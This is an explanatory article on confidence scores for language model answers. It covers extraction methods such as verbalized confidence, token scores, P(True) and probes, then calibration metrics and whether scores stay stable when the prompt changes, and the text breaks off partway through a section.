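# Do confidence scores from language models survive a change of prompt, and how can one test it?

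## What is a confidence score for a language model's answer, and how is it obtained?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, assigned to a language model's finished answer to estimate how likely it is to be correct. The model writes the answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one.

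Generating an answer does not directly produce the probability that the answer is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) explains that the probability of a string of words differs from the probability that the string is a correct answer, because after faulty reasoning the wrong result may be the most likely text to come next. Researchers have therefore devised procedures to estimate the probability of correctness from whatever information is available from the model. These are called confidence extraction methods (papers also use the terms "elicitation" and "estimation").

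Developers use the scores to decide when a system should withhold an answer, pass it to a person, or send the question to a stronger model. Researchers also compare models by how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) is about these comparisons.

### One answer, scored several ways

One question in SciQ, a collection of crowdsourced science questions, asks for the name of the electrode where oxidation occurs. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, correctly answers "the anode". In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) applied ten methods to this answer and got confidence scores from 0.75 to 1.00.

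The most direct method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which is called verbalized confidence. Xia and colleagues let the model answer, then asked in a second message for the probability that the answer was correct. Qwen, for example, wrote 0.95. Other researchers ask for the answer and the confidence in a single message, as Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) did for the simplest method in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They also tried opening a fresh session and presenting the answer as a "possible answer", with no sign of who wrote it. If the model replies with a phrase instead of a number, the researcher needs a conversion table. Xia and colleagues' table converts "About Even" to 0.5 and "Almost Certain" to 0.95.

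A token score uses the probabilities that the model computed for the tokens of the answer. Multiplying them together would punish long answers merely for being long, so the usual choice is the geometric mean. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$, with $t$ standing for the rest of the prompt and $a_{<i}$ for the answer tokens before the $i$-th:

$$s = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid t, q, a_{<i})\Big)^{1/n} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i \mid t, q, a_{<i})\Big)$$

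Suppose "the anode" comes out as three tokens, "the", "an" and "ode", with probabilities 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99 (invented numbers; Qwen's actual token score was 0.96). Their product is 0.75, and the score is its cube root, 0.91. Now suppose the model could just as easily have begun with "anode" and no article, so "the" gets only 0.30. The score drops to 0.66, although the chemical claim is the same. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that a single unusual word can have this effect. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, make the more general point that a token score measures confidence in how the model phrases a claim, which is only partly confidence in the claim.

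*Functional Entropy* (2026) lists the lowest single token probability as an alternative to the mean. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, sum the log probabilities without dividing by length, then rescale the sums across the test set, so an answer's score depends partly on which other questions are in the set. One can also score an answer that the model has not just generated. *LUMOS* (2026) joins the question and answer into one text and reads off the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The scoring context is the text that precedes the answer when it is scored. It may differ from the answer prompt, which is the full text from which the model produced the answer.

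P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, "the anode", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. Qwen's score was 1.00. The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. Their models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, typically gave scores close to 50% when the prompt held no worked examples. The models did better after seeing several of their own attempts at the question before judging one. If a service returns no token probabilities, one can ask the True/False question repeatedly and use the share of "true" replies as the score, as *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) does.

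Sampling agreement needs no question about confidence at all. One asks for the answer many times, with some randomness switched on, and counts how often the same answer comes back:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i \text{ means the same as } \tilde{y}\}$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the answer to be scored and $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_M$ are the samples. If eight samples out of ten read "anode" or "the anode" and two read "cathode", the answer "anode" scores 0.8. A person, or more often another model, has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Hobelsberger and colleagues avoid this yes/no decision by averaging a similarity measure over all pairs of samples. The method requires several full responses for every score, and a wrong answer gets a perfect score if the model gives it in all ten samples. Xia and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because their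 own test already depends on comparing several responses.

Other methods require training. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier, trained on answers graded right or wrong, that takes one of these lists and outputs the chance that the answer is correct. The choice of token matters a good deal. SAPLMA, a probe that Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023, reads the last token of the answer and gave "the anode" 1.00. P(IK), the probability that "I know", also comes from Kadavath and colleagues and reads the last token of the question. It gave 0.90, and because it runs before the model has written anything, the score would have been the same if the model had answered "the cathode".

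A probe can be very small. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) built one with 2,305 parameters on top of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained the probe on about 75,000 graded answers.

A confidence score can also come from a second model, usually much smaller, without changing the original model. This predictor takes the question and answer as plain text and is trained on graded examples to predict whether the answer is correct. Calib1, the predictor in Xia and colleagues' comparison, gave the answer "the anode" a score of 0.77. Its input doesn't include the instructions, so a change of prompt can affect the score only by changing the answer.

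| Method | What it requires | Where a prompt enters | "The anode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | text in and out | answer prompt, then the confidence request | 0.95 |
| Token score | token probabilities | scoring context, usually the answer prompt | 0.96 |
| P(True) | token probabilities, or repeated runs | answer prompt, then the True/False question | 1.00 |
| Sampling agreement | text in and out, many runs | answer prompt, at every sample | not scored |
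| Probe on the answer (SAPLMA) | activations and graded answers | all text up to the answer's last token | 1.00 |
| Probe on the question (P(IK)) | activations and graded answers | all text up to the question's last token | 0.90 |
| Separate predictor (Calib1) | text and graded answers | only through the answer | 0.77 |

The choice of method often depends on how much access one has to the model. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues studied text-only methods partly because the commercial models of the day, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, returned only text. OpenAI's later GPT-4o also returns probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough for Xia and colleagues to run five of their ten methods on it. Probes still require access to the model's weights.

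### The parts of a prompt

"The prompt" covers several things that can vary separately:

- The wording of the question. Mahaut and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases of each question, kept those that preserved the meaning (about eight on average), and also translated the questions into French and Polish.
- The answer instruction. Xia and colleagues use ten, among them "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation".
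- Worked examples, that is, other questions with their answers placed before the real one. Kadavath and colleagues used up to 20.
- A request for reasoning, such as an instruction to analyze the problem step by step before answering.
- The confidence request, where the method has one. *I-CALM* (2026) has a fairly elaborate version, which asks for four decimal places and lets the model reply "I don't know".
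- The chat template. Software wraps each message in fixed markers so that the model can tell the user's text from its own, and users rarely see them.

The confidence request affects only verbalized confidence and, in its True/False form, P(True). Everything else on the list can change the answer, and so can affect the score from any of the methods. The score often changes even when the answer stays the same.

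### Telling a good score from a bad one

In this example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Score A is 0.95 for five answers, all correct, and 0.85 for the other five, only one of which is correct. A second score is 0.60 for every answer. The last column shows Score A with its two values replaced by better ones.

| | Correct? | Score A | Lazy score | Score A, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
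| Answers 1 to 5 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Answer 6 | yes | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Answers 7 to 10 | no | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ECE (lower is better) | | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers scored 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

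$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

For Score A, the upper bin has confidence 0.95 and accuracy 1.0, a gap of 0.05. The lower bin has confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.2, a gap of 0.65. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.35. The lazy score has one bin, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Hobelsberger and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, as here, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins that hold equal numbers of answers. With only ten answers, the second method puts one in each bin, and the lazy score's ECE rises from 0 to 0.48. Ten answers are too few for a serious ECE estimate, but the same effect is a reason to distrust small differences in ECE between small test sets.

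The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Score A's four wrong answers at 0.85 each have a squared error of 0.7225, and together they account for nearly all of its Brier score of 0.29. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score is minimized only when each confidence equals the true chance that the answer is correct, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. A score that gives every answer the same confidence therefore cannot reach the minimum unless every answer is equally likely to be right.

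AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs. Score A orders 20 of them correctly and ties on the other four, so its AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. The lazy score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

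Score A ranks the answers well but is badly calibrated. It does worse on ECE, and even on the Brier score, than the lazy score, which contains no information about any particular answer. The calibration is easy to fix. Moving 0.95 up to 1.00 and 0.85 down to 0.20 keeps the order, leaves the AUROC unchanged, and lowers the Brier score to 0.08. (This correction was fitted to the same ten answers it is tested on, which makes the result look better than it should. In practice one fits it on separate graded answers.) Platt scaling, a common method, fits a scale and a shift and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. No such correction can make the lazy score separate right answers from wrong ones, because that score does not rank the answers.

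In real data, too, calibration can be worse where ranking is better. Averaged over Xia and colleagues' models, the token score had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.68 on SciQ. On PopQA, where the questions often concern obscure people and things and accuracy was nearly 50 points lower, calibration was far worse (ECE 0.39) and ranking much better (AUROC 0.84). Platt scaling reduced the ECE on PopQA to 0.28 and did not change the AUROC. On SciQ, it raised the ECE slightly, to 0.10, and lowered the token score for the anode from 0.96 to 0.75.

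Alves and Vermeersch give the clearest example of a confidence score that has low calibration error but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Their evidence comes from their one small model and almost entirely from SQuAD, where the model is given a passage containing the answer. Verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57, while their probe had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. The verbalized scores had a low ECE because they took only eight distinct values across more than 10,000 answers, clustered near the model's overall accuracy. Platt scaling then reduced the probe's ECE to 0.006.

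Alves and Vermeersch measured what share of answers a system could release without human review if 95% of the released answers had to be correct. The share was 62.1% with the probe and zero with verbalized confidence. On six question sets not used to train the probe, its share fell to 20.7%, even when the threshold was chosen again using those same answers.

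## What would it mean for a confidence method to be robust to prompting?

In 2023, researchers could already change how well calibrated a model looked by asking for its confidence at a different moment. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried several ways of getting confidence scores from models fine-tuned with human feedback, such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Verbalized confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models gave to their own answers. But there was more than one way to ask for it. In the one-stage version, a single message asks for the answer and for the probability that it is correct. In the two-stage version, the model answers first, and a second message asks for the probability. For gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, *Just Ask for Calibration* gives these expected calibration errors:

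| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two stages | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the error nearly doubles. On SciQ, verbalized confidence has a lower error with one message, but a higher error with two, than a score based on the model's probability for the answer itself, which had an error of 0.256. The gap between the two versions was much smaller when the model had to offer two guesses instead of one. Tian and colleagues left open how to reduce this sensitivity.

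The one-stage message also changes the prompt for the answer, so the model may have given different answers, and a change in accuracy can change ECE. These numbers therefore don't show that any particular answer got a different score. Whether the method failed depends on what one wanted it to do.

### Four things one might want

Someone who hopes that a confidence score will survive a change of prompt could be hoping for any of these:

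- The same answer keeps its score.
- The answers keep their ranking, from most to least confident.
- The score is calibrated under each prompt.
- The better of two methods under one prompt is still the better one under another.

If a new prompt changes neither the answers nor their scores, the ranking and the calibration error stay the same too. But the ranking or the calibration error can also stay the same when the scores change. In the table below, a model gives the same eight answers under an old prompt and a new one, and four of them are correct. The last two columns show two ways the new prompt might change the scores. All the numbers are invented.

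| | Correct? | Old prompt | New prompt inflates | New prompt reshuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 and 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Answer 3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Answer 4 | no | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Answer 5 | yes | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers 6 and 7 | no | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Answer 8 | no | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| ECE | | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

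When the new prompt inflates the scores, the answers keep the same ranking, but the scores are no longer calibrated. A system that releases every answer scored above 0.60 would release four answers under the old prompt and all eight under the new one.

The reshuffled scores are more troubling because the usual statistics, ECE and AUROC, are unchanged even though the scores of half the answers have moved by 0.50. The score for Answer 3, which is correct, has dropped from 0.75 to 0.25. A researcher who reported only ECE and AUROC for each prompt would conclude that changing the prompt had no effect.

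A prompt can also change the answers. Suppose a model gets six out of ten questions right when asked for short answers, and gives every answer a score of 0.6. When asked to reason step by step, it gets eight right and gives every answer a score of 0.8. The scores are calibrated under both prompts, although every score changes. A method that gave 0.6 under both prompts would fully meet the first demand, because its scores would not change, but those scores would be 20 percentage points too low under the step-by-step prompt.

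A new prompt can change two methods' errors a lot without changing their ranking, or reverse the ranking with only a small change in error. If two methods have ECEs of 0.10 and 0.20 under one prompt and 0.25 and 0.35 under another, both have become much worse but their ranking is the same. If they start at 0.10 and 0.11, a change of 0.02 in one of them can reverse the ranking. The reversal on SciQ involved both a small initial gap and a large change. The one-stage score led its competitor by only 0.022, and moving to two stages added 0.106 to its error.

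A confidence method can keep one property when the prompt changes while another shifts. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) tests a procedure that lets a model label data and aims to keep the rate of wrong labels near a chosen target. The test used Qwen3-32B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with three prompts that differed in phrasing and required output format. The rate of wrong labels stayed near its target under all three, but statistical power was lower under the prompt that made the model err more often. The scores of individual answers may also have changed, though that may not matter to a user of the procedure.

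How robust a confidence method must be depends on how its scores are used. A team that applies a fixed threshold needs the scores to stay about the same when the prompt changes, while a team that reviews the least confident 5% of answers each day only needs the ranking to stay the same. Xia and colleagues suggest that public question-answering systems should prioritize stable confidence scores, so that they abstain consistently as prompts evolve. They consider the traditional calibration metrics sufficient where the prompt is fixed and answers vary little.

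### A formal definition

Xia and colleagues define robustness as the first of the four demands, with some tolerance. They write a confidence method as a function $f(y, x, t)$ of the answer $y$, the question $x$ and the rest of the prompt $t$. Given a set $\mathcal{T}$ of prompts that mean the same, the method is robust if

$$|f(y, x, t) - f(y, x, t')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t, t' \in \mathcal{T}.$$

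The answer is the same on both sides. A prompt can affect a score by changing the answer or by changing how the method scores a given answer, and the definition is only about the scoring. It also covers every pair of prompts. If an answer scores between 0.90 and 0.94 under nine prompts and 0.70 under the tenth, the method fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.24. (P-RB, the metric they compute in practice, averages over questions, so a high value is compatible with some bad failures.)

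The definition does not set the size of $\varepsilon$, and even a small value can be too large. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an answer may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.82 under another. A system that releases only answers scoring at least 0.80 would withhold this answer under the first prompt and release it under the second.

A method can also satisfy the inequality trivially. Calib1, the separate predictor, satisfies it with $\varepsilon = 0$ because its only inputs are the question and the answer, not $t$. So does a method that gives every answer a score of 0.5. Xia and colleagues therefore add two requirements that compare answers under a fixed prompt. *Stability* requires answers with the same meaning to have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and *sensitivity* requires answers with different meanings to have scores more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

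A simulation shows that a confidence method can have good calibration and ranking even if it ignores the answer it is scoring. The simulation has 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and the chance that an answer is correct depends only on the difficulty of its question. One simulated method scores answers only by the difficulty of the question, so all ten answers to a question get the same score, right or wrong. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, which would look excellent in most papers. Its stability is a perfect 1.00, but its sensitivity is 0 because its score doesn't change with the answer.

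The sensitivity requirement seems too strong as written, though. If a model has no idea which of three candidate answers is right, the sensible score for each is one third, but the definition would count that as a failure. Two different wrong answers may also both deserve a score near zero. The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that all wrong answers to a question have the same meaning. It would be enough to require that the score can change with the answer, not that it differs for every pair of answers.

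### The argument from coherence

Equivalent prompts should get the same confidence score. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) derives this requirement from the idea of a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition. A proposition is the content of a claim, whatever words express it.

Their construction starts from the set $\Omega$ of all the ways the world might be. In each possible world $\omega$, a question has one correct answer, $A_{[x]}(\omega)$. The square brackets group together all wordings with the same meaning. The model is uncertain which world is the actual one, and a probability measure $P$ represents that uncertainty. Its confidence in an answer is then the total probability of the worlds where that answer is correct:

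$$c([x],[y]) = P\big(A_{[x]} = [y]\big)$$

Rewording a question doesn't change the set of possible worlds in which a given answer is true, and a set of worlds has only one probability. So a method's score $\hat{c}$ can represent a credence only if $\hat{c}(x,y) = \hat{c}(x',y)$ for any answer $y$ whenever the questions $x$ and $x'$ mean the same thing.

This requirement rests on an older argument about betting, from Frank Ramsey's work of 1926. If a contract pays one dollar when "the anode" is the right answer, we can treat the model's confidence as its fair price for the contract. If the score is 0.80 under one wording and 0.60 under another, a trader can sell the contract to the model for 80 cents in one conversation, buy it back for 60 cents in the next, and keep 20 cents whether or not the answer is right.

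Matta and colleagues use $c$ as a standard, without claiming that language models have such credences. They ask whether the observed scores could have come from any credence of this kind. Scores that change with the wording could not have come from one. The model may have no coherent belief to report, or the method may measure its belief badly.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to credences about the same proposition, held on the same evidence. Many prompt changes alter the proposition or the evidence.

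### Scores that were never credences

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to explain why a token probability is not a credence. Say that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model might meet it in three kinds of prompt:

- The prompt is the beginning of a sentence about the toss. A model that has learned its training text perfectly gives "heads" the probability with which people write it there, and people may write "heads" more often than this coin lands that way.
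- The prompt asks for a prediction. Guessing heads every time is right most often, so an ideal predictor gives "heads" a probability of 1.
- The prompt asks how likely heads is. The correct reply is 60%.

The token probability of "heads" should change when the prompt asks for a prediction of a coin flip instead of a sentence about one, even though the coin is the same. Something similar can happen with factual questions when a researcher replaces "Paris is the capital of" with "Q: What country is Paris the capital of? A:". Token probabilities also depend on the stage of training. Pretraining fits the model to the distribution of text, while later reinforcement learning rewards single responses, and the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best one. Developers add a penalty that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Wagner and Abend conclude that one shouldn't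 read token probabilities as probabilities of events, and that the model should state such probabilities in its output instead.

Sampling agreement has the same problem. Matta and colleagues point out that the frequency with which a model generates an answer equals its credence only under an extra assumption, which work on sampling usually leaves unstated. The randomness comes from how the software picks tokens, and if it is switched off, all ten samples agree, even though the model has no new information about electrodes.

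Token scores and sampling agreement should still be robust to prompting. A developer who uses one of them to decide which answers to release is treating it as the chance that an answer is correct, and that decision shouldn't depend on a detail of the wording. A stated probability, which Wagner and Abend recommend using, is at least meant to describe that chance, but it can still vary with the prompt. The calibration error of this method nearly doubled on TriviaQA when the request for a probability moved to a second message.

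*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) instead treats the prompt as part of the measuring instrument. A fixed rule determines the instruction, the placement and format of the evidence, the order of the fields and the phrases the model may reply with. The output is a probability distribution over those phrases, and the quantity of interest has to be inferred from it. If this view is right, raw scores from two prompts need not agree, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings need not. The scores should agree after each prompt's scores are corrected separately, which amounts to requiring calibration under each prompt.

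### Prompts that change the evidence

Credences ought to change when the evidence does. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence that a reasoning model gives before it starts thinking from the confidence it gives after answering. With $z$ for the reasoning and $\hat{y}$ for the answer, they are

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

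The earlier number is the model's confidence that it can solve the question, and the later one is its confidence that this particular answer is right. The two can differ on any one attempt, but by the rules of probability the earlier number should equal the average of the later ones. If reasoning leads to a confidence of 0.9 on half the attempts and 0.3 on the other half, the confidence beforehand should be 0.6.

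This defense doesn't apply to the one-stage and two-stage requests of 2023. In both, the model's context contains the question and its answer when it writes the probability, so if the same answer gets a different score, new information about the answer doesn't explain the change.

Matta and colleagues also test a change in evidence that should affect the score. They take questions that need two steps, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person was born. They compare the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, after it has been told the result of the first. The second step can't be harder than the full question, so confidence on it should not be lower. For Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, sampling agreement was lower on the second step for 31% of the questions. A method that always gave both the same score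 would have passed, because the test only requires that confidence not fall.

In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) responded mainly to contradiction and barely moved when the user asked again or agreed with the answer. This is roughly what one would want from a robust method, since a contradiction may be evidence if it comes from someone likely to know, but asking again is not. Verbalized confidence moved mostly with the number of turns, which is not evidence about the answer either. That effect came largely from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

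### Paraphrases that are not equivalent

Deciding which prompts mean the same thing is harder than the notation suggests. Psychologists have debated a similar question about how decisions are described to people. *Framing Effects* gives the usual definition, that a framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of a decision lead to systematically different choices. Many researchers take such effects as a sign of incoherence. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) objects that logical equivalence is not enough to support that conclusion. The descriptions must also be *information equivalent*, meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

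The standard example is ground beef, which people rate more favorably when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an explanation in which this is not a mistake, because a speaker who says "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than that, and the listener understands the implication.

The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. People tend to ask where oxidation *really* occurs when they think the obvious answer is wrong. A model trained on human text could have learned this pattern, and lower confidence in the obvious answer would then be a reasonable response to the wording.

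The wording of a prompt can hint at the answer, depending on who chose it and when. A user who writes "really" in a question may know something about the answer. A developer who puts the same instruction in front of every question, before seeing any of them, can't be hinting at the answer to a particular one, so if the score changes as though the instruction were a hint, that change is noise. The prompt doesn't always show which case applies.

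Rewording a question can make it ambiguous, which is a good reason to test changes to the instruction first. Xia and colleagues therefore kept each question word for word and varied only the instruction. They concede that bolder changes are difficult to make without altering the meaning of some questions.

### Which changes should move the score?

Prompt robustness is best defined as requiring that confidence stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that do not affect whether the answer is correct. For a fixed answer, this means roughly the following:

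| Change to the prompt | Should the score change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction or different chat template | No, if accuracy is unaffected | It has nothing to do with the question |
| Confidence request moved to a second message | No | The question and answer are the same |
| Question repeated, or asked later in a conversation | No | Repetition and delay are not evidence |
| Question paraphrased | No, if the wording carries no hint | It is the same proposition |
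| Reasoning added before the answer | Yes, if it affects accuracy | The answer rests on more work |
| Relevant passage or intermediate result added | Yes | There is new evidence |
| Someone disputes the answer | It depends on how likely they are to be right | Disagreement can be evidence |

The first row includes a condition because changes of phrasing and format alone can raise the error rate, as they did for Qwen3-32B on MMLU. If one knows only which prompt produced an answer, an answer from the less accurate prompt deserves less confidence. So one has to compare accuracy under the two prompts before treating a change as irrelevant. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the change is irrelevant to every question, but if accuracy really differs, the score shouldn't stay constant. It should be calibrated under each prompt, even if the same answer then gets two different scores.

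## Why does the probability of the same answer change with the text before it?

A language model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it, so a token score is the probability of one particular string after one particular text. The score combines the probability that the model replies in that form with the probability that it chooses that answer given the form. A change of instruction can greatly alter the first probability without altering the second.

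### Form and choice

Suppose a chat model is given only the bare question "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?", and that "Paris" is a single token. The model will often begin with "The", on its way to a full sentence. If it opens directly with the name of a city only 20% of the time, and 80% of those openings are "Paris", the token score of "Paris" is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Now add an instruction to give only a short guess. The model opens with a city 95% of the time, and the city is still Paris in 80% of those cases, so the score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. It has risen almost fivefold, although the model favors Paris over London exactly as much as before. (These numbers are invented.)

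In symbols, let $a$ be the answer, $q$ the question, $t$ the rest of the text before the answer, and $F$ the event that the reply has the same form as $a$:

$$P(a \mid t, q) = \underbrace{P(F \mid t, q)}_{\text{form}} \times \underbrace{P(a \mid F, t, q)}_{\text{choice}}$$

The equation always holds, because a reply that is the string $a$ must also have the form of $a$. But a new instruction may change more than the first factor.

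Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, divide the probability more finely. A model writing a biography may hesitate between giving a year of graduation and a field of study, between the words "art" and "painting", or between painting and acting. Only hesitation between painting and acting suggests a possible factual error. Their method isolates it with a ratio. $M$ is the set of possible next words with the same meaning as the chosen one, and $C$ is the set of next words that would make the same type of claim:

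$$\frac{\sum_{w \in M} P(w \mid \text{text so far})}{\sum_{w \in C} P(w \mid \text{text so far})}$$

Suppose a model gives "painting" a raw probability of 0.30, "art" 0.20 and "acting" 0.10, and the other 0.40 goes to words that would begin a different type of claim. The ratio divides the total for "painting" and "art" by the total for all three words, which gives 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. For seven models and in four languages, the ratio was better than raw probabilities at finding false claims in biographies, so the part it discards seems to be largely noise for that purpose.

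The usual averaging over tokens hides some of the effect of form, especially in long answers. The first token often settles the form. Suppose its probability is 0.16 under one instruction and 0.76 under another. If two certain tokens follow it, the geometric means are 0.54 and 0.91, so the score changes much less than it would for a one-token answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) suggests that later tokens often have high probabilities because the first piece of a word helps to select the word and the remaining pieces only complete it. Punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits also had higher average certainty than ordinary words in every model the paper covers, so a change of layout could shift an average even if the content stayed the same.

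For multiple-choice questions, one can measure the form factor by adding up the probabilities of the valid option letters. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. They computed the ECE from the raw probability of the chosen letter, and again after dividing that probability by the total for all valid letters. The two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in about a quarter of the 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt version. In the worst case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment task with a changed output format, the ECE was 0.891 from raw probabilities and 0.066 after the division.

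The gap was largest for prompts with worked examples or a changed format, where much of the probability often went to other letters or to words that begin a line of reasoning. Such words also lowered the measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Average accuracy dropped from 0.80 to 0.14 when the prompt asked for reasoning and the software read only the first character of the reply. Scoring the same replies by their final answer recovered nearly all of the loss.

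The form factor can also rise without the model choosing any better. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that listing the options in the prompt greatly raised the total probability on them but did not always raise accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially for OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, two models trained only to predict text.

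### Spellings, spaces and markers

Even when a model replies in the expected form, several strings can express the same answer, and its probability is split among them. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) named this problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues illustrate it with a question about what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, with the options "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which means nearly the same as the correct option but isn't listed.

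They also worked out when this can change the model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable. But the token score can still understate the model's confidence in an idea. If the 0.10 belonged to "bathtub", the model's confidence in the idea of a bath would be 0.65, while the token score would still be 0.55.

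Rewording a prompt can move probability from one synonym to another. In a medical example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt. Under an equivalent prompt, they have 0.20 and 0.40. The total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times, but the score for "urgent review" alone falls by more than half. Adding the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing removes this problem. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, are remarkably well calibrated when one samples many answers and groups them by meaning.

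Spaces can also change an answer's probability, because a tokenizer often has one token for a letter and another for the same letter with a space before it. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with "Answer:", and researchers disagree about whether the next space belongs to the prompt or to the answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on MMLU with 15 models. Treating the space and the letter as one token reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 4B from 0.074 to 0.017 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.026 to 0.005. It also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5% to 63.9%. A few models became slightly worse calibrated, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

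This result shows a limit of the two-factor account. *Mind the Gap* normalizes the probabilities over the option letters, which removes the form factor, yet accuracy and calibration still changed. So the space must have affected the choice too. Correcting for form therefore can't undo all the effects of a meaningless detail, because such a detail can also change which answer gets the highest probability.

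The chat template also puts text in front of the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and applying the chat template added only another 2.7, while accuracy rose by about one point.

### The same answers in three contexts

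Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the scoring context matters for free-text answers. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU. Each pairing of a model with a dataset is one setting, which makes 20 settings.

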